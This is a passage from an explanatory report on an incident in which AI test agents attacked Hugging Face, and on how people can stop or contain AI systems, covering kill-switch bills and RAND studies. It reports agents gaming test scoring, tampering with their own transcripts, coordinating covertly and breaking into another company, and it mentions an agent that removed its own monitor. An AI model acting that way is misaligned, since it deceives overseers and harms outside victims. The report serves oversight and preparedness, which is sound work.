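The three outside researchers, who took no payment, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Such a search is likely to confirm what a company already knows. When the researchers pointed out this limitation, OpenAI gave them transcripts from nearly all the agents that had used the main message board. The researchers ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

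To test whether this was enough, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, often running to millions of words or word fragments. The researchers therefore had AI agents do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers ran into safety filters, as Hugging Face had, until OpenAI gave them a version without the filters for hacking.

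The analysis agents made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an attempt to slip a malicious change into Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. The researchers noticed no lies but could not rule them out, particularly because Sol had cooperated with other agents during the attack.

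They say, convincingly, that they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI. But the invoice company's rule against using an agent's own model to investigate it is meant for this situation. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's machines could have checked a sample of Sol's conclusions, and Hugging Face had already shown that such a model could analyse this attack.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, showed one command where the agent had run another. All the cases the researchers found were small experiments meant to fool the test's automatic scoring, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to find. Agents also had administrator access to Artifactory on 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, and could have changed messages then, though the researchers think this unlikely.

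The researchers also could not question the main model, which OpenAI said it had locked away from its own researchers too. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They acknowledge that, while drafting it, they were aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

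The study's most important limit was its agreed scope, which left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the company's response. The study is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but not a check on OpenAI's account of the decisions its staff made on 27 June, 5 July or 19 July. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its main findings, but did so as an adviser engaged by OpenAI.

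Despite these limits, the research adds to OpenAI's technical report, which describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. Many already believed that their tasks were impossible. If these findings are right, hiding the solutions would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking Hugging Face.

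### What responders could have known

The warnings of May and June seem to point to Hugging Face more clearly in hindsight than they did at the time, because nobody had seen anything like the attack before. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. On 27 June, responders had no particular reason to expect hundreds of agents to break into another company, and they could not have known about flaws in Artifactory that nobody had yet discovered.

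The June responders did know that the agents were using a shared service in ways OpenAI had not intended, and that was enough to justify a pause. What they knew about the message board should also have reached the people in charge on 5 July. OpenAI says those leaders were unaware of the board, although the responders had found it eight days earlier and another team had seen signs of it in May. Criticising this failure requires the least hindsight, because people at OpenAI already had the information.

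A pause on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI could have found the administrator accounts, repaired Artifactory and restarted within days, as it did in July, and the same model might have found another way out. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but this does not mean that the response would have worked.

### Changes to escalation and decision rights

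OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The procedure will define which behaviour staff must escalate and how they should respond at each level of severity. Examples of such behaviour include trying to get around a boundary, coordinating between agents or runs without authorisation, and bypassing another company's security controls. The same procedure will cover concerns that employees raise and alerts from automatic monitors.

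It will also specify which teams must take part, since this incident involved security staff and the researchers who train and test models. It will specify who has authority to pause or end an activity, isolate a system, impose other containment measures, coordinate warnings to affected companies, and approve a return to service. OpenAI was also building tools that could halt tests across the company by type of task or agent. Much of this was still in development when OpenAI published its report on 26 August.

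Under the new triggers, the early warnings would count as unauthorised coordination, both the notes that agents left for one another in May and the activity that responders found on 27 June. Clear authority over restarts would also have made someone responsible for asking on 7 July what had changed. But this would have helped only if that person knew about the message board, so the escalation rules matter more than who approves a restart.

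The published description has no obvious trigger for what happened on 17 July. The process it describes starts with the behaviour of OpenAI's models and with security signals, but on that day the useful signal was another company's public announcement. OpenAI could add a rule that staff check whether their own agents were responsible whenever anyone reports an attack by unidentified agents. The invoice company needs a similar rule for when a supplier calls about a strange payment, even if every dashboard looks normal.

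## Who may order a stop, and plans for AI beyond its owner's reach

OpenAI's new procedure specifies who inside the company may stop a model. The law determines whether anyone outside could force the company to stop one. Financial regulators have had rules on stopping automated trading for years, while lawmakers are still debating most other uses of AI.

### Duties already in force

In 2010 the SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, for US brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Their controls must "prevent the entry of orders that exceed appropriate pre-set credit or capital thresholds". The broker must generally manage those controls itself, so that a customer with a fast trading program cannot loosen them. The rule requires limits that work before an order is sent, but does not mention a kill switch. Knight Capital broke the rule in 2012.

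Under Article 12 of an EU regulation known as RTS 6, a firm that trades by algorithm must also have "kill functionality", the ability to "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders". The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so it can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest. Exchanges must have a similar function, which helps a firm that has lost contact with its orders, but neither function reverses completed trades.

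The EU's AI Act extends the idea beyond finance. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The EU has postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Paying invoices is not a listed use, so the invoice company would probably have no such duty even then.

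Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, according to The Next Web. Outsiders do not know whether it has ever used this power, because the EU's AI Office publishes nothing about it. Taking a model off the market does not prevent its developer from running it privately. OpenAI says the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never on the market, and it is unsettled whether even the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers that case.

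### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US government has already taken AI models offline once, using an export control law meant for other purposes. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued a directive under that law, and Anthropic's two most powerful models went offline as a result. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the interruption as temporary. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, argues that procedures should be set before an emergency. He says officials had to improvise in this case because they had no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

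Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their alternative, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model answering requests, cut off users and shut the system down.

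The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Four kinds of event count, provided that they happen outside structured testing:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
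- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model).

The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would not give the department access to the company's servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance, by inspection if necessary. This resembles the later steps in the invoice company's procedure, with someone other than the operator verifying the stop.

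Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A company with $500 million of annual revenue from its model earns about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be ruinous. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its model earns more than $20 million a day, and could afford to pay the fine and keep defying the order. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which is probably the stronger threat against a company of that size.

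The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. House Democrats have elected him to their fourth most senior post, which may help the bill in the next Congress if this one doesn't pass it.

### Other American proposals

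The FRONTIER Act, another House bill from July, would let the government intervene earlier, before an incident occurs. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials would have to predict an incident, however, and a company could dispute a prediction more easily than deaths that had already occurred.

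Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would let developers decide when to shut down their AI models. His AI Emergency Button Act would require every advanced model sold in the US to have a kill switch controlled by its developer. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul offered a committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay. Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to act (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

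The Stop Rogue AI Act addresses the more ordinary problem that organisations often do not know what agents they have. It would direct NIST to write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built it and revoking its access at any time. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply these standards when they buy and use agents. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, dates the bill's introduction to 9 September, but a week later WLRN still listed it among bills that had not been formally introduced.

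| Proposal | Who could order the stop | What would justify it | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | A covered incident has occurred | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's own judgement | One senator blocked the shortcut |
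| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation using the agent | The organisation's own judgement | Announced on 9 September |

Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that California already has a law calling for independent oversight of AI companies, and that Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order in September to speed up its implementation. The article is mainly about a more drastic federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

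### Whether the trigger fits the danger

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a test and that OpenAI had not released the model. The bill exempts red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and "other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and a lawyer could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents were inside another company's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", which might still cover the attack.

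Some exemption for tests is necessary. Without one, a company that ran a stand-down drill and found an agent ignoring the order would have created a covered incident, and companies would soon stop running difficult drills. A better exemption might end as soon as the system affects anything outside the test.

For systems in ordinary use, the trigger is very broad. An agent that misreads an instruction is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended, and the bill sets no minimum harm for that. If a released model removed its own monitor, as OpenAI's coding agent did in October, it would probably count too. This breadth is useful because hiding from a monitor warrants action before anyone dies. It also gives the secretary a lot of discretion, since an order must be "proportionate" but the secretary need not show that any damage is likely.

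A mistaken order could last for days. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it must obey the order in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. After that, the company can go to a federal appeals court.

The longer that wait, the surer officials should be before they order a shutdown. Suppose a shutdown costs the model's customers $50 million a day, and leaving a dangerous model running would cause $1 billion of damage. A mistaken shutdown that lasts five days costs $250 million, so under the earlier formula, C/L, the order is justified only if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 25%. If officials could correct a mistake within a day, the threshold would fall to 5%. People who worry most about dangerous AI therefore have a reason to want quick appeals, because officials could then act on weaker evidence.

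Reporting would also be slow, because a company would have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident to tell the department. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so its report would have been due on 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack ended. The secretary could order a stop in time only if a victim gave warning or a company reported much sooner than the law required.

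### Services that depend on the model

Paul's main objection was that AI is spreading through the whole economy. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under the AI Kill Switch Act they probably would not, because a hospital's software is very unlikely to meet the $500 million revenue test. But that software may send queries to a model that does meet it. If the secretary shuts that model down, the prescription checks will stop too, even though nobody found anything wrong with them.

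The bill directs the secretary to consider this when writing the detailed rules, which could include milder measures such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability, or moving the services that rely on it to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version is a sensible fallback unless it learned the same bad behavior, as several of OpenAI's related models might have.

Customers have to prepare for a government order to stop a supplier's model themselves. The invoice company's agents get every decision from such a model, so an order could stop them all even if they were working perfectly. This would have the same effect as cutting the link to the model, and the runbook needs a page for it. The engineer should pause any scripts that are still running, compare the agents' last entries with the bank's list and call in the clerks. Staff would have to test another company's model on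 old invoices before switching the agents to it, even if they wanted to switch within the hour.

### Who decides that a model is out of control

The developer usually knows the most about what its model is doing, but it loses money by stopping the model and may not want the public to learn why it did. Kennedy's bill would still leave the decision with the developer, so the bill's value would depend on how willing companies are to act against their own interests. Several have done so this year, though mostly after an incident had already embarrassed them.

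Government officials have less to lose from a shutdown and can consider harm to outsiders, but they depend on the company for evidence. The Next Web reports that OpenAI declined a request from two members of Congress for the logs of the July attack. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary subpoena documents and testimony, though a subpoena is of little use in the first hour. Officials may also have their own motives. A secretary could be reluctant to switch off a model that the armed forces use, or too ready to switch off one whose maker had criticised the president.

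It seems best to let either the developer or the government order a pause, and to make restarting harder than pausing. The developer can act within minutes on what it sees, and the government can act if the developer will not. Similarly, the invoice company lets the engineer block payments alone but requires the finance director to approve a restart. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves companies free to stop their own systems and lets the secretary order a stop too, but it does not specify what a company must prove before the secretary lifts an order.

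### When there is no owner to order

All these powers depend on a company still being able to switch the model off. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published by his office, Ted Lieu argues that the bill is urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" are already breaking into other companies. Closed-weight models normally run on computers their developer controls or rents. Open-weight models can run anywhere, and their developer cannot recall a downloaded copy. The worst case is a model that copies itself onto computers whose owners do not know it is there.

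Responders would then need to keep the system from spreading or doing more harm, and to get rid of it. Getting rid of it is much harder. Suppose copies are on 10,000 computers and responders have a 99.9% chance of finding and deleting each one. They would miss ten on average, and the chance of deleting every copy would be about one in 22,000. If the remaining copies doubled every day, there would be about 10,000 again in ten days. Deletion therefore achieves little unless something else first stops the copies from spreading.

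RAND published two studies of the problem in 2025. The first, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani and colleagues, divides the work into detecting a loss of control, escalating it to people who can act, and containing the damage. A company's runbook has much the same stages, but here the people who notice the incident, the people with authority and the people who own the computers may be in different countries.

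The second, Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what governments could do if an AI had already spread around the world. It examines three options, all unattractive.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, where each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electrical equipment over a huge area. This might shut down many of the computers the AI was using, but some computers would survive. It would also knock out power grids, and people would die without clean water, refrigeration and hospital care. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

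Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but no single organisation controls it. Governments would have to persuade or force thousands of network operators to disconnect, and the internet is designed to route traffic around missing links. The shutdown would also stop payments and cut off many of the people trying to organise the response, as Facebook's engineers found on a small scale in 2021. Copies of the AI could keep running on disconnected machines.

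The remaining option is to use other software against the AI. Governments could release simple programs that spread across computers and use up the capacity the AI needs, or build a more capable AI to find and disable it. Either would have to break into other people's machines and might get out of control itself. An AI capable of defeating the first one could also be more dangerous than it.

### Preparing the hardware in advance

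Controls on the chips would cause less collateral damage, but somebody would have to install them years before the emergency. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid "operating license". If the authorities stopped renewing the licences, an AI using those chips would lose its computing power.

The length of a licence would involve the same trade-off as the life of an access token, except that a fault in the licensing service could shut down everybody's chips. Authorities who did not know which chips the AI was using would have to refuse licences for all chips. The think tank accepts that the current technology needs strengthening against attack, and that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to act together. Older chips without the mechanism would keep working.

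The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, favours wider preparations. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), its researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis discuss measures such as tracking AI chips, gathering them in a limited number of registered data centres and inspecting those centres. With such measures in place, a government would at least know where the large computers are and whom to contact. The measures would help less against an AI small enough to run on ordinary machines.

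### An attack with no known culprit

Even a government with all these tools would have to decide whether an AI was responsible. Participants playing senior US national security officials in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise found that the choice of response depends on the answer.

Officials who blame a rival government may retaliate against it and keep what they know secret. If they instead blame an AI that nobody controls, they need that same government to share evidence and disconnect computers on its territory. Retaliating first could make this help impossible to get, while asking a guilty government for help would show it how much the investigators had discovered.

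An exercise like this can show how informed people might disagree under pressure, but not that any of the measures they chose would work. Real officials would also have better intelligence and more to lose. The confusion in the exercise seems realistic, since nobody identified whose agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended.

Doubt about the culprit also weakens the case for drastic action. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that an AI is behind an attack and that, if one is, a partial internet shutdown would have a 10% chance of defeating it. The shutdown then has only a 5% chance of helping, so it would be worth ordering only if the harm it might prevent were more than 20 times the harm it would cause. Officials can start with steps that make sense whoever is responsible, such as isolating damaged systems, replacing stolen credentials and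 moving hospitals and power stations to manual operation. Hugging Face expelled its attacker this way without knowing who it was.

These plans for an AI beyond anyone's control have never been tested or used in a real emergency. Rehearsing a worldwide shutdown would cause much of the damage of a real one. Governments could still test parts of the plans by checking whether the duty officer in another capital answers the telephone at night, whether network operators recognise a genuine order to disconnect, and how long a hospital can manage offline.

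The invoice company would have no say in such a decision, but it might lose its connection to the bank for days. Its clerks could not pay urgent suppliers by hand either if the bank's own systems were cut off. The most useful preparation may be to get the haulier who insists on payment before delivery to agree to deliver on credit for a week in a national emergency.
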